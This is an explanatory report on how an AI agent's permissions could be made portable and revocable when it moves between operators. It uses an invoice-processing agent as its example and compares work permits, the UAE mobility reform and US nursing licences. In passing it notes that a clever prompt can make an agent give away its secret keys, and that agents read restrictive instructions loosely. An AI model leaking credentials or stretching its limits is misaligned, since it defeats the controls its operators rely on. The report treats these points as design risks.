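# Portable and revocable authorisation for AI agents that move between operators

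## What it means for an agent's permission to be portable and revocable

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions in other systems, such as paying an invoice, filing a form or booking a flight. Somebody has to permit each of those actions. A permission is portable if it stays valid, or if someone can quickly reissue it, when a different organisation takes over running the agent. It is revocable if someone can withdraw it before its planned end. The two properties partly conflict, because the more places a permission can end up, the more places whoever granted it has to reach to cancel it.

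Computer scientists have studied for decades how to share and withdraw permissions, and engineers are now applying that work to agents. Most of it assumes that one organisation runs the agent throughout. Far less of it deals with agents that move between operators.

### An invoice agent and the parties around it

An invoice-processing agent, for example, reads incoming invoices, checks them against purchase orders and approves payment. The company that built it is the developer. Firm A deploys the agent and runs it day to day, so Firm A is the operator. Firm A lets it approve payments of up to 5,000 euros each, for 90 days. Firm A is also the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, because the agent spends Firm A's money. The operator and principal can be different parties. If an accounting practice ran the agent for its clients, the practice would be the operator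 and each client would be a principal.

When the agent approves a payment, a request goes to the payment system at Firm A's bank. That system, the receiving service, must accept or refuse the request. An issuer is a body that issues a licence, permit or credential (a digitally signed statement that others can check) and vouches for its content. For example, an audit firm would be an issuer if it tested invoice agents and signed a certificate for those that passed. Later, Firm A stops using the agent, and Firm B wants to deploy it.

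"The agent" is an ambiguous term. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the trained model, the agent that someone configures from it with instructions and tools, the running process, and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated to it. One configuration can run as thousands of processes, or instances, at once. Firm B could therefore obtain the same model and configuration without involving any instance that Firm A runs, a complication that does not arise with licences for people.

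### Acting across organisations, and changing operator

Suppose Firm B supplies Firm A, and Firm A's agent logs into Firm B's supplier portal to dispute a charge. The agent is then acting across organisations, but Firm A still runs it and is responsible for it. Firm B only has to check whether Firm A authorised the request.

A change of operator is different because Firm A stops running the agent and Firm B starts. The money now belongs to Firm B, the bank may have changed, and it isn't clear that any permission Firm A gave still applies.

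The technical literature mostly deals with cases like the supplier portal. *You've Got the Wrong Use Case* (Karp, 2026) gives an example in which Alice, at one company, asks Bob, at a second, to back up a file, and Bob asks Carol, at a third, to copy it. Alice has never heard of Carol, so if Carol misuses the file, the audit fails. This is a real difficulty, but nobody in the example changes employer.

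Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) note in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the companion report to a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, that some agents outlive the user session that first authorised them. Organisations then need a policy on whether credentials "expire, transfer, or require re-authorisation". They do not choose among these options, and the end of a session is a much smaller change than an agent's move to another company. They also want credentials to be "non-transferable by the agent", which stops the agent from passing on its authority but leaves open whether people may do so.

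### What could move to Firm B

The model and its settings are the easiest parts to move. *Open Agent Specification (Agent Spec)* (2025) describes a common format for an agent's configuration, so that the same agent can run on different software frameworks. Firm B might need Firm A's help only with settings that Firm A wrote itself, such as its approval rules.

Memory is harder to transfer. After two months, the agent has stored which suppliers bill twice and what freight normally costs. Some of that would help Firm B, and some of it is Firm A's confidential business. Commercial memory products also typically work with a single host or cloud, according to *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026).

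The transfer is at least technically possible. In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) moved a working agent from a laptop to a desktop and back, then replaced its model and the software around it, then switched its chat channel from Slack to Telegram. Its identity record, its memory and 22 past task numbers survived, but none of these moves changed the operator. Their design does not require passwords and other secrets to be copied, because the new machine can supply its own. Any added capability there needs fresh authorisation, since "Copying memory does not copy authority", as one of the paper's headings puts it. Their scheme treats an independently governed copy as a descendant with a new identity and its own private data, and Firm B's agent would probably count as one.

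Proof of competence, such as the audit firm's certificate, seems natural to carry over, provided that Firm B deploys what the audit firm tested. Bengio and colleagues ask model developers to signal material changes, such as further training, so that someone can attest to the agent again. *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (2026) argues that, for the marketplaces and enterprise platforms that host agents, economically useful portability requires both an entitlement and a policy on evidence. Firm B would need the right to take the agent and an agreed way to show that the new version can still do what the old one did.

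Using a record of conduct requires deciding whose account to trust. Firm A's logs could show how many payments the agent approved and how many it got wrong, but they also list suppliers and prices, so Firm A may prefer to keep them private. Even a complete record need not bind whoever receives it. *Governable Individuals* (2026), which concerns robots that keep learning, proposes that when skills or experience pass from one machine to another, the receiving side should decide what to admit, regardless of the sender's reputation. Firm B and its bank could reasonably do the same.

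The agent must not keep its access to Firm A's accounts when it moves to Firm B. If the copied configuration still contains an old access key, Firm B's agent could pay Firm B's bills with Firm A's money. Zhao and Zhao's safeguards against two copies acting at once work only if both copies cooperate. They say that to stop a stray copy with usable credentials, someone has to revoke the credentials or have the outside service reject the copy.

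### Who is asking, and whether it may

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation determines what that party may do. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that a service learns little about one from the other. A bank may know exactly which software is requesting a payment of 4,000 euros and still not know whether to release the money. It may also confirm that the payment is authorised without learning which employee authorised it.

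A change of operator pulls the two apart. Firm B's bank could recognise the developer's signature on the software just as Firm A's bank did, so part of the authentication carries over, while the authorisation has to start from nothing. That is unfortunate, since Otsuka and colleagues judge authentication to be the most mature part of agent identity and find that existing standards handle delegation only in simple cases. (Delegation means passing some of one's own authority to another, who then acts on one's behalf.)

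Bucci, Caballero and colleagues doubt that identity should be so central. Their *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the standards group Decentralized Identity Foundation, argues that a service should ask for proof that a request is authorised and focus less on who is making it. Its reasons are that a clever prompt may get an agent to give away its secret keys, that many agents exist for only seconds, and that an agent can never be the responsible party. Responsibility has to lie with whoever gave the agent its task, or with the company that supplied the agent or the model. Flanagan gives liability as perhaps the best reason for identifying an agent, so the two positions are closer than they look. For the invoice agent, both require that someone be able to tell on which day Firm A's responsibility stopped and Firm B's began.

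Licences and grants differ in the same way. A licence is an issuer's statement that the holder is qualified for a kind of work, whoever engages the holder. A grant is the authority that a particular principal or operator gives over its own accounts, data or money. Firm B can use the audit firm's certificate, which works like a licence, but has no claim to Firm A's 5,000-euro permission, which is a grant. A permit can fall between the two. It is an authority's permission to do stated work for a fixed term, sometimes for only one named employer or operator.

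*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a grant of permission formally. Ownership ties an agent to a responsible human, Alice. Delegation is a separate signed credential, which Alice issues with the agent as its subject. It lets the agent trade up to 50,000 dollars between times t₁ and t₂, unless Alice revokes it sooner. If someone else became the owner, Alice's credential would not authorise the agent to trade with the new owner's money.

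### Scope, term and the ways a permission ends

The scope of a permission is the list of actions, resources and limits it covers. The invoice agent, for example, might be allowed to approve invoices of up to 5,000 euros each, paid from one account to suppliers already on file. Twenty approvals at the maximum come to 100,000 euros, so Firm A probably wants a daily total as well. It should also have the bank or the payment software enforce these limits because, as Bucci and colleagues warn, agents interpret instructions loosely, especially those that restrict them.

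The permission is meant to end by expiring after 90 days, which happens even if everyone at Firm A has forgotten that the agent exists. Expiry also means that the receiving service has to keep a record of a cancelled permission only until the date it would have expired. Extending the term requires a new decision by Firm A, which can base it on how the agent performed. Firm B cannot renew a permission it did not grant, so it has to grant its own.

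Suspension halts the agent's permission temporarily. If the agent pays the same invoice twice on day 40, Firm A can suspend its permission for a week while someone investigates, and the terms should state whether the 90 days keep running during the suspension. Revocation withdraws the permission permanently before day 90, and Firm A should revoke it when the agent leaves. Firm A has to make the revocation take effect at the bank, because a note in its own files would not stop the agent from making payments.

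An audit trail is a tamper-protected record of who acted, for whom, under what permission and with what result. Ordinary logs do not meet this standard. Bucci and colleagues give the example of Bob, who asks Alice to let Carol read one of Alice's files. The log shows that Alice changed the setting but not that Bob asked her to, so if Carol misuses the file, Alice may not know whom to hold responsible. An invoice log must record both the approval and the name of the person who gave the agent its authority.

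### Stiegler's seven properties of sharing

The foundation's draft tests permission systems against a list by Marc Stiegler of HP Labs of what people rely on when they share things in the physical world. *Rich Sharing and Personal Channels* (2012) retells a story that accompanies the list. In an emergency, Marc asks Alan Karp to park his car in Karp's garage. Karp can't, so he asks a neighbour to do it and to get the garage key from Karp's son. Nobody finds this strange, but the same arrangement sounds ludicrous if the car is a file and the garage is a computer account.

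| Property | Meaning | With the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | One can delegate without undue delay | A finance manager sets the agent up the same afternoon |
| Attenuated | One can share part of a permission | The manager may approve 50,000 euros, the agent 5,000 |
| Chained | One can delegate a delegated permission | The agent lets a helper program read invoices but not pay them |
| Composable | One request can use permissions from several sources | The agent combines Firm A's payment permission with a supplier's permission to read its portal |
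| Revocable | One can withdraw a delegated permission | Firm A cancels on day 40 |
| Accountable | Each delegator can name a responsible party | Firm A knows who answers for the helper program |
| Cross-organisation | Delegation works between organisations that do not trust each other or share information | A supplier's portal can check Firm A's permission |

Stiegler's own list had six entries. In the mailing-list thread *Delegation technologies*, Karp (2026) counts revocation as the seventh and says Stiegler forgot it. Mark Miller replied that revocation is just attenuation over time. Chris Hibbert disagreed because, in several systems he had used, narrowing a permission was trivial, while withdrawing one took work and was not always possible. Hibbert's point matters more when an agent changes operator, because Firm A cannot assume that a system able to limit the agent to 5,000 euros can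 also cut it off.

Revocability matters most at the handover, and it has to cover more than the permission Firm A gave the agent. Karp's slides describe one case where Bob loses his access after passing it to Dave, and another where Bob holds a second permission to the same file from someone else. Firm A would also have to cancel the helper program's access and find out whether anyone else, such as a subsidiary, gave the agent a separate permission.

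An agent's permission can't be portable or revocable in this sense if the agent has been using an employee's login. Bucci and colleagues call that impersonation, and reserve "delegation" for access that the giver can revoke separately and trace to the person or program using it. Impersonation seems to be common. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures in which only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while the rest run them on shared access keys or on credentials inherited from people.

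Accountability comes next, because somebody has to know which firm is responsible for which payment. The dynamic property matters for Firm B because staff will be tempted to leave the old access active if a new grant takes three weeks.

Chaining permissions from one operator to the next is more awkward. Firm A could legitimately delegate its permission to Firm B for a few weeks so that the agent can finish outstanding invoices, but the agent would still be spending Firm A's money under Firm A's grant. A flat ban on delegation may not be safer. In *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, Karp argues from his years of consulting that people get round such bans by sharing credentials, after which no one can tell who did what.

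The cross-organisation property solves only part of the problem, because it lets Firm A's permission work in other firms' systems but gives Firm B no authority of its own. It would help with the audit firm's certificate, which Firm B should be able to check without trusting Firm A. Composability has little bearing on the handover. All seven properties describe how someone who has authority can share it. They do not cover how an agent might earn a standing that outlasts any one principal, for which work permits and professional licences are better models.

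### Six questions for any permission

The same questions apply whether the holder is a nurse, a car company or a piece of software. For the invoice agent at Firm A the answers are short:

- Who holds the permission? The agent as Firm A has deployed it. A copy at Firm B holds nothing until Firm B makes a grant.
- What does it cover? Approving invoices of up to 5,000 euros each.
- How long does it last? 90 days.
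- Who renews it? Firm A, if it wants to.
- Who can end it? Firm A, though its bank can also refuse the agent's requests.
- Who can inspect its use? Firm A and its auditors. Firm B can see the record only if Firm A agrees to show it.

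## Work permits tied to one employer and permits that move with the worker

Governments have long had to decide whether foreign workers keep their permission to work when they change employers. A tied permit, such as the UK's Skilled Worker visa, names one employer, and a worker who wants a different job has to apply again. A transferable permit, such as the US H-1B, also names an employer, but a new employer can replace the old one without the worker having to stop working. An open permit, such as Canada's permit for abused workers, names no employer.

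### The H-1B: the new employer files and the worker starts

The H-1B is a temporary US status for jobs that need specialised knowledge and at least a bachelor's degree. An employer has to petition for it, and the worker's status typically depends on the approved petition, according to *Options for Nonimmigrant Workers Following Termination of Employment* (2025) from USCIS, the immigration agency within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The first approval lasts up to three years and the maximum stay is six, according to the law firm olender.pro. Time abroad doesn't count towards the six years. Some workers waiting for permanent residence can stay longer, but those without an available immigrant visa number first need USCIS to approve an immigrant petition for them, according to FindLaw's *Ever-moving Target*.

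Before Congress made the H-1B portable, its holders were in "effectively captive jobs", according to ACC Docket's *The Latest Updates on H-1B Visa Sponsorship*. Now the new employer files its own petition before the worker's authorised stay ends. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #62W* (2016), the petition must be "nonfrivolous" and include an approved labor condition application, in which the employer makes commitments on pay and working conditions. The worker can then start the new job without waiting for USCIS to decide.

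The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that this permission to work lasts until USCIS decides on the petition. The worker can move to a third employer while the second employer's petition is pending, but each petition has to qualify separately. Temple University's *Portability of H-1B status* warns of complications if USCIS denies one of the petitions after the worker's earlier status has expired.

The employer also decides whether to apply for renewal. If it files on time, the worker can generally keep working for up to 240 days past the expiry date while USCIS decides. Officers must currently defer to an earlier approval when the parties and the facts are the same, unless they find a material error, a material change or new information. Mondaq's *DHS Proposes To End Deference To Prior Approvals* (2026) reports that DHS proposed dropping this rule in October 2026 because it thinks deference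 carries mistaken approvals forward. The rule never helped new employers much, since a change of employer changes one of the parties. So although H-1B portability lets the worker start a new job sooner, USCIS still assesses the new employer's petition in full.

A worker who loses the job has a grace period of up to 60 consecutive days, or until the authorised stay ends if that is sooner. The worker gets only one such period per authorised stay and has no right to work during it, and DHS may shorten or refuse it (Shen, 2026, *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce). According to ACC Docket, the worker may not learn that the period was shortened until afterwards, when the next employer files.

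In September 2026 DHS proposed abolishing the 60-day grace period, so that workers would fall out of status the day after their job ended. The official abstract, reproduced in NoticeWatch's *Eliminating the Discretionary 60-Day Grace Period* (2026), gives the aim as restoring a "direct relationship" between status and the specific job. Comments closed on 10 November, and DHS had not issued a final rule when the Argentine newspaper El Cronista covered the proposal in *Foreign workers who lose their jobs in the U.S*.

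An average of 65,752 workers a year lost or changed jobs in fiscal years 2021 to 2025, and 5.77% of them had a new petition filed within the 60 days, according to DHS figures reported in La Nación's *El DHS propone eliminar una protección que permite permanecer hasta 60 días* (2026). That is about 19,000 people over five years. The total includes workers who changed employer by choice, so 5.77% isn't the success rate for people who were laid off. The low share could mean that few workers need the period or that 60 days is too short to find a sponsor.

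### The Skilled Worker visa: what happens when the sponsor loses its licence

In the UK, an employer needs a sponsor licence before it can bring in a foreign worker. It then issues each worker a certificate of sponsorship, which supports the visa application. The worker's permission therefore depends on the employer's licence, and the Home Office can end both by acting against the employer.

The Home Office usually starts by suspending the employer's sponsor licence. The employer then has 20 working days to respond in writing, according to DavidsonMorris' *Sponsor Licence Revoked?*. The UK government's page *Employees* states that staff already in their jobs can keep working, but the Home Office won't process their visa extensions until the suspension ends.

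If the Home Office revokes the licence, it cancels the certificates and cuts each worker's visa to 60 days, or to the time remaining if that is shorter. The worker must apply for a new visa within that time or leave the country. Anyone involved in the employer's wrongdoing must leave immediately, and anyone who has a visa but hasn't yet travelled loses it. A single revocation affects the sponsored workers on every visa route the employer uses, according to Ward Hadaway's *What happens if the sponsor licence is revoked?*, and the employer can't appeal where the rules make revocation mandatory.

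The 60 days run from the date the Home Office serves its decision on the worker. It can do this through a notice in an online account, so the 60 days can start before the worker has read the decision, as Chambers and Partners (2026) warn. Regional partnerships give care workers some help in finding a new sponsor, and Citizens Advice's *Losing your job if you have a Health and Care Worker visa* tells workers to email them straight away.

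A takeover is the closest parallel to an agent's change of operator, because the worker may keep the same workplace and duties while the legal employer changes. The new owner has 28 days to apply for a sponsor licence, and if it doesn't, the Home Office cuts the worker's visa to 60 days. A tied permit can therefore continue under a new employer, provided the new owner is willing to take on the same responsibilities as the old one.

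### Canada's open permit for abused workers

Many migrants in Canada hold work permits that name one employer. If that employer abuses them, or they are at risk of abuse, they can apply for a permit that lets them work for almost any employer. According to the Government of Canada's *Open work permit for vulnerable workers who are victims of abuse*, the exceptions are employers listed as ineligible because they broke the rules and businesses that regularly offer striptease, escort services or similar services.

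In Canada, a migrant worker who is abused in their job, or at risk of abuse, can apply for an open work permit without a job offer or a processing fee. The immigration department, IRCC, defines abuse broadly enough to include fraud, threats and reprisals for reporting a breach. The officer must have "reasonable grounds to believe" that the abuse or the risk exists, a standard that IRCC's *Open work permits for vulnerable workers* places above mere suspicion and below the balance of probabilities. Officers should not contact the employer to check the worker's account. A worker who has broken the conditions of the old permit can still qualify.

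This permit is meant to give a worker time to find a new job and, where necessary, a new permit. Officers may issue it for 12 months, which IRCC thinks is roughly how long that takes. They may issue a second one only if the original employer-specific permit is still valid and the abuse or the risk of abuse continues. In February 2026, IRCC added guidance on situations that may not amount to abuse and on supporting documents (IRCC, *Program delivery update*, 2026).

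### What happened when the UAE loosened the tie

Until 2011, a migrant worker in the United Arab Emirates whose contract had ended could renew with the same employer, or move to another if the old employer signed a no-objection certificate. Workers who did neither had to leave the country for at least six months. Some employers reportedly charged substantial fees for the certificate. From January 2011, workers no longer needed it once their contract had expired, but they still needed it to change employers mid-contract.

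Naidu, Nyarko and Wang (2015), in *Worker Mobility in a Global Labor Market*, compared migrants whose contracts expired after the reform with those whose contracts expired before it. Standard contracts ran for three years, so one that ended in 2011 had begun in 2008, before anyone was seriously discussing the change, and workers could hardly have timed their contracts to benefit. The economists followed each worker from three months before the contract ended to three months after. They matched a payroll company's records of 427,265 workers at 20,366 firms to Ministry of Labour contracts to see who had switched employer and who had gone home.

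Earnings after a contract expired rose by about 11% compared with the period before the reform. People who leave the country drop out of the payroll data, which could distort that figure. Filling in extreme values for them gave a range of 3% to 18%. Estimated working hours did not rise, so longer hours probably don't explain the gain.

The reform doubled the chance that a worker would change employer at the end of a contract, but the rate had been very low and rose by only about two percentage points. The monthly chance of leaving the country after a contract expired fell by about four points, and firms kept more of their workers than before. People who stayed with their employer, 97% of the sample, had almost the same increase in pay as everyone else. Employers seem to have paid more because their workers could now leave. In the paper's model, pay rose from 56% of what a worker's labour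 was worth to the firm to as much as 73%.

The reform had less favourable results for workers still abroad. Firms with more contracts running out hired about 2% fewer newcomers (for a typical difference between firms in expiring contracts) and paid them about 3% less to start with. These estimates are less certain, because both only just reached a loose standard of statistical significance in the simplest comparison, and the pay result weakened in a restricted sample. The reform also shortened new contracts from three years to two, which may have affected pay. *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets* (Naidu, Nyarko and Wang, 2016), the published version, reports the same overall pattern.

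The 11% is not a reliable estimate for the H-1B. Most of the UAE workers were in construction, and typical pay was around 300 dollars a month. La Nación reports median pay of 131,000 dollars a year for H-1B workers who used the grace period to change sponsor. Wang told Knowledge at Wharton that less educated workers gained more from the reform, perhaps because skilled workers already had some bargaining power. She also said that migrants in the US have a path to citizenship.

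In *The Benefits and Costs of Guest Worker Programs*, Naidu, Nyarko and Wang (2023) later tested whether these jobs are worth taking. They worked with construction companies to assign UAE job offers at random among several thousand job seekers in India. Those who got an offer earned 30% more. This is a point in favour of letting people in on restrictive terms rather than keeping them out, but the experiment didn't compare restrictive terms with freer ones.

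### The arguments for and against tying

The main argument for tying permits to one employer is accountability. The UAE's system grew out of an older custom in which a guarantor, the *kafeel*, was liable for the debts, safety and good conduct of the person he vouched for. A British sponsor can lose its licence and is listed on a public register, so an inspector knows where to go. DHS makes a related point about the grace period, when a worker has status but no employer.

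But a transferable permit also has a named employer on file whenever the worker is working. A new H-1B employer, for example, has to file before the worker starts. A strict tie only adds the old employer's hold over the worker, which an inspector doesn't need. Before the UAE reform took effect, one employer complained in a news report, "now we will lose this control". The accountability argument is stronger against fully open permits, where the authority may not know who the current employer is. Canada's list of barred employers only partly makes up for this.

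Tying permits to one employer may also make employers more willing to recruit abroad, since they can expect to keep the workers they bring in. The UAE results on newcomers are weak but consistent with this. Naidu and colleagues cite an argument by Weyl (2014) that the Gulf's restrictions are desirable because migrants earn so much more there than at home. The reply is that the reform raised pay for workers already in the country by far more than it reduced hiring or starting pay. I don't think that settles the matter for someone in Kerala who never gets an offer, and the study doesn't provide a way to add up gains and losses across the two groups.

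One argument against tied permits is that they make workers dependent on their employers, who can threaten to end their right to stay in a way other employers can't. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada lists fear of reprisals and of immigration trouble among the reasons workers don't report abuse, and notes that farm workers and caregivers often depend on their employer for housing too. Canada issued just over 2,000 open permits for vulnerable workers in 2023 and nearly 10,000 in 2025, according to Moving2Canada. The rise may partly reflect better awareness of the permit, so it doesn't measure how much abuse there is.

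An escape route like Canada's does help, and defenders of tying can argue that it deals with the bad cases and leaves the rest of the system alone. But the worker has to produce evidence, and after a year will often need another employer-specific permit. The route also doesn't help workers whose employers obey the law but pay less because the workers can't leave, which is the problem the UAE reform eased.

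### The invoice agent under each design

If a financial regulator required agents to have a permit to approve payments, an agent would need both the permit and a grant from its operator. Firm B would therefore still have to make its own grant under every design.

| Question | Tied permit | Transferable permit | Open permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds it? | The agent as Firm A runs it | The agent, with its current operator on file | The agent, in the version the regulator tested |
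| What does it cover? | Approving payments at Firm A | Approving payments at the operator on file | Approving payments at any operator not on a barred list |
| How long does it last? | A fixed term, or until Firm A stops running the agent | A fixed term for each operator, within an overall maximum | A fixed term, whoever runs the agent |
| Who renews it? | The regulator, if Firm A asks | The regulator, if the current operator asks | The regulator, if the developer asks |
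| Who can end it? | The regulator, or Firm A by dropping the agent | The regulator; Firm A can end only its own use | The regulator; an operator can end only its own use |
| Who can inspect its use? | The regulator, at Firm A | The regulator, at the operator on file, with older records at Firm A | The regulator, once it knows who runs the agent |

If the permit is tied to one operator, Firm B must apply for a new one and cannot use the agent until the regulator decides. An open permit lets Firm B start the same day, but if the agent pays a fraudulent invoice, the regulator may first have to find out that Firm B was running it. Requiring each operator to register before it starts would solve that problem, and would also make the open permit similar to a transferable one.

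The transferable permit looks like the best fit, with some changes. Under the H-1B rules, the worker can start when the new employer files, and a later refusal ends the job. Firm B's agent could make thousands of payments between filing and refusal, and some of that money might be impossible to recover. The regulator could set a lower payment limit until it decides. It would also have to specify whether Firm B's filing ends Firm A's permission, because a copy of the agent could keep running at Firm A.

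The date of the handover also needs a reliable record. According to La Nación, US officers applying the H-1B grace period have had to look through payroll documents to work out exactly when someone stopped working, in more than 1.9 million cases since late 2017. Firm A and Firm B could avoid most of that work by both signing a record of the handover when it happens.

The British rules on suspension let staff keep working while the Home Office investigates their employer, which protects people who have probably done nothing wrong. These rules would need reversing for agents. If the regulator suspects that Firm A is running its agents carelessly, it should probably stop them from making payments before it investigates. Revocation through the operator is more useful. If an accounting practice ran the agent for 40 clients and lost its permission to operate, that one decision would stop the agent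 for all of them. The clients would need some notice, or a replacement operator, to keep their bills paid.

### Which reasons for portability apply to software

The case for avoiding dependence on one supplier applies directly to AI agents. A client that can move its agent, with its permit, to another accounting practice can object more effectively when the first one raises its fees. The UAE results suggest that the option to leave may matter even if few clients use it, although construction wages are only a loose guide to software service prices.

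Shen argues that the grace period lets employers recruit people whom the immigration system has already vetted. A regulator could likewise reuse its tests of an invoice agent that hasn't changed, but it would still need to check Firm B's controls, such as who sets the payment limits and who reviews the logs.

Canada lets workers keep working while it considers their renewal applications, and IRCC's April *Program delivery update* (2026) confirms that they can do so even after their interim letter expires. Without such a rule, a processing delay could cost someone months of wages. A similar rule for the invoice agent would protect suppliers waiting for payment. Firm A could let the agent finish invoices it had already checked but not accept new ones.

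Higher pay, escape from an abusive employer and time for a family to rearrange its life all matter to the worker's own welfare, which is why the H-1B grace period lets a person stay in the country without working. The invoice agent has no household to move and no wages to lose, so Firm A can switch it off on the day its permission ends and Firm B can start its own copy whenever its permit and grant are ready.

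## Nursing licences that are valid in many US states

A nurse keeps her licence when she changes hospitals because it isn't tied to an employer. The licence confirms that she is qualified, and each hospital decides whether to hire her. Each US state issues its own licences, so a nurse used to need a second one to work in another state. The Nurse Licensure Compact, an agreement among states to recognise each other's licences, removes most of that duplication.

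A nurse who changes hospitals is like an AI agent that changes operators. Moving to another state is like entering another regulator's territory, which an agent may or may not do when it changes operators.

### One licence from the home state

Under the Nurse Licensure Compact (2015), a nurse applies to the nursing board of her home state, the member state where she mainly lives. If she qualifies, the board issues a multistate licence. She then has a "multistate licensure privilege" in every other member state, which is a right to practise there that depends on her home licence.

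All member states apply the same eleven requirements for a multistate licence. Among other things, a nurse must have graduated from an approved programme or a verified foreign equivalent, passed the national nursing exam (the NCLEX) and submitted fingerprints for a criminal record check. A nurse with a felony conviction is ineligible, while boards judge nursing-related misdemeanours case by case. A nurse who doesn't meet the requirements may still get a single-state licence, which is valid only in the state that issues it.

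The licence is valid in many states, but a nurse must follow the law of the state where the patient is, even if she treats the patient by video from home. Nurse practitioners and other advanced practice nurses can't use this compact and have a separate one, according to a summary held by the Minnesota Legislative Reference Library (2022).

Eight states put the original compact into operation in 2000, but new states became slower to join because it didn't require criminal background checks, according to the Interstate Commission of Nurse Licensure Compact Administrators' *Nurse Licensure Compact Commission Annual Report* for fiscal year 2025. The members added the common requirements when they rewrote the compact, and the new version began operating in January 2018. A bank deciding whether to accept another country's certificate for an invoice agent would probably also want to know what checks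 the certificate involved.

As of 2026, 43 states and territories have enacted the compact, according to the Massachusetts Board of Registration in Nursing's *The Nurse Licensure Compact (NLC)*. Some have not started using it. Massachusetts signed it into law in November 2024 but aims to start in May 2027, because the board first has to change its regulations, application process and computer systems. Connecticut, Guam and the US Virgin Islands also had not started when the commission wrote its annual report.

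### What happens when the nurse moves

The Interstate Commission of Nurse Licensure Compact Administrators' *Final Rules* (2024) require a nurse who moves to another member state to apply for a licence there within 60 days. She can keep practising on her old licence while the new board considers her application. When the new board issues its licence, the old board deactivates its own, so she has no gap between licences and never holds two multistate licences at once.

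When a nurse moves to a new home state, that state's board checks her against all the common requirements. Nurses who already held multistate licences when the 2018 version of the Nurse Licensure Compact came in could keep them without meeting the new requirements, but only until they moved. If a nurse moves while under investigation, the old state can finish the investigation, and the new home state receives the result.

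If she moves to a state outside the compact, her old licence becomes a single-state licence, valid only in the state she has left.

These rules suggest when an agent's old permission should end, a question that H-1B portability raised. If regulators followed the nursing rule, Firm A's permit would end when the regulator issued Firm B's, not when Firm B applied. Since a copy of the agent could keep running at Firm A, the regulator would also have to get Firm A's bank to refuse the copy's requests.

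### Which state can discipline the nurse

Suppose a nurse lives in Texas and treats patients in Arizona. Arizona can suspend or revoke her right to practise there, but only Texas can act against the licence itself. If Texas restricts the licence, she loses the right to practise in every other member state until Texas lifts all its restrictions.

Arizona has to report what it did, and Texas must treat the conduct as seriously as if it had happened in Texas. Texas may rely on Arizona's findings of fact, but it follows its own procedures and applies its own law. If Texas decides that her conduct doesn't justify restricting the licence, she can still work in the other member states, except any that act separately.

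Sometimes a board puts a nurse into a monitoring programme, typically for addiction, instead of disciplining her. Her home state's board then deactivates her right to practise in other states until she finishes the programme, though she may still be able to work in her home state. A regulator could similarly let an agent that has made unexplained errors continue under close supervision at Firm A but bar it from moving to Firm B.

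### How the news spreads

Boards, including those outside the compact, exchange this information through Nursys, a database run by the National Council of State Boards of Nursing. All 58 of the council's members supplied data in 2026, covering about 6.9 million registered and practical nurses, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *States with the most, fewest licensed nurses per capita*.

Compact members have 15 calendar days to report a change, such as a suspension. The public can see a nurse's name, licence status, expiry date, any final or emergency discipline, and whether the nurse may practise in other states. Only boards in member states can see significant information from a current investigation. A board shares this information if a preliminary inquiry suggests more than a minor infraction, or if the nurse seems to be an immediate threat to the public, in which case it can do so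 before the nurse knows about the investigation.

A nurse who thinks an entry is wrong has to prove it. This seems harsh, because the entry could keep her from working in some 40 states and the boards can usually check their own records more easily than she can.

States sometimes reverse old disciplinary decisions. In April 2026, Kansas voided disciplinary actions going back to 2005 that were taken against nurses for matters unrelated to nursing practice, after some former nurses testified that the board had punished them for simple administrative errors. Other nurses objected that some of the violations were serious, as HPPR's *Governor signs bill voiding certain disciplinary actions at Kansas Board of Nursing* (2026) reported. If a state's law requires it to expunge a record, the compact requires the record to be expunged from the shared database too. Expunging the record wouldn't by itself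 reopen a decision that another state's board had already based on it.

### The hospital decides separately

A licence doesn't entitle its holder to a job, or to do everything the profession covers. A surgeon's licence typically lets her practise medicine in general, but each hospital decides which procedures she may perform there by granting her "clinical privileges". It might approve hernia repairs but refuse heart surgery because she has done too few heart operations or because it has no suitable intensive care unit. US hospitals usually review these privileges every two or three years.

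Hospitals control most registered nurses' work through job descriptions, training and competence checks rather than formal privileges. A nurse who is new to a ward may have to show that she can use its infusion pumps before she works alone. From July 2027, staffing agencies in Nebraska must also document that each temporary worker meets the minimum requirements of their post, according to the National Law Review's *Nebraska Bans Noncompetes for Healthcare Staffing Agencies* (2026).

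A clinician therefore needs both a licence from the board and approval from the hospital, and either can end without the other. If a hospital stops letting a surgeon perform an operation, she keeps her licence and can apply to another hospital. If the board revokes her licence, she cannot operate even with the hospital's approval.

The invoice agent's licence and its operator's grant could work the same way. When the agent moves from Firm A to Firm B, Firm B could rely on the licence but set a lower limit than Firm A's, perhaps 500 euros for the first month. The bank would have to check both the licence and the grant with each payment, so that a revoked licence stops the agent even if Firm A has forgotten to cancel its grant.

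This arrangement depends on the operator making its own assessment of the agent. Hospitals have experienced clinicians who can watch a new nurse work, and they risk being sued if they choose badly. A small firm may have nobody who understands the agent and rely on the licence alone.

### Operation Nightingale and the false diplomas

In January 2023, US prosecutors announced charges against more than two dozen people over the sale of fake diplomas and transcripts from Florida nursing schools. Law & Crime reported that the schools had issued more than 7,600 fake diplomas. Buyers paid as much as 15,000 dollars, according to ABC11's *Fake nursing degree*. The Hospitalist puts the usual price of a real practical nursing course at 10,000 to 15,000 dollars, so buyers mainly saved time and work.

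The investigation, Operation Nightingale, led to 30 convictions in 2023, and a second phase produced further charges. *Fraud Charges Filed Against 12 Defendants in Phase II of Operation Nightingale* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Florida, 2025) put the number of fake diplomas at about 7,300. If that count doesn't overlap with the earlier one, the total is nearly 15,000.

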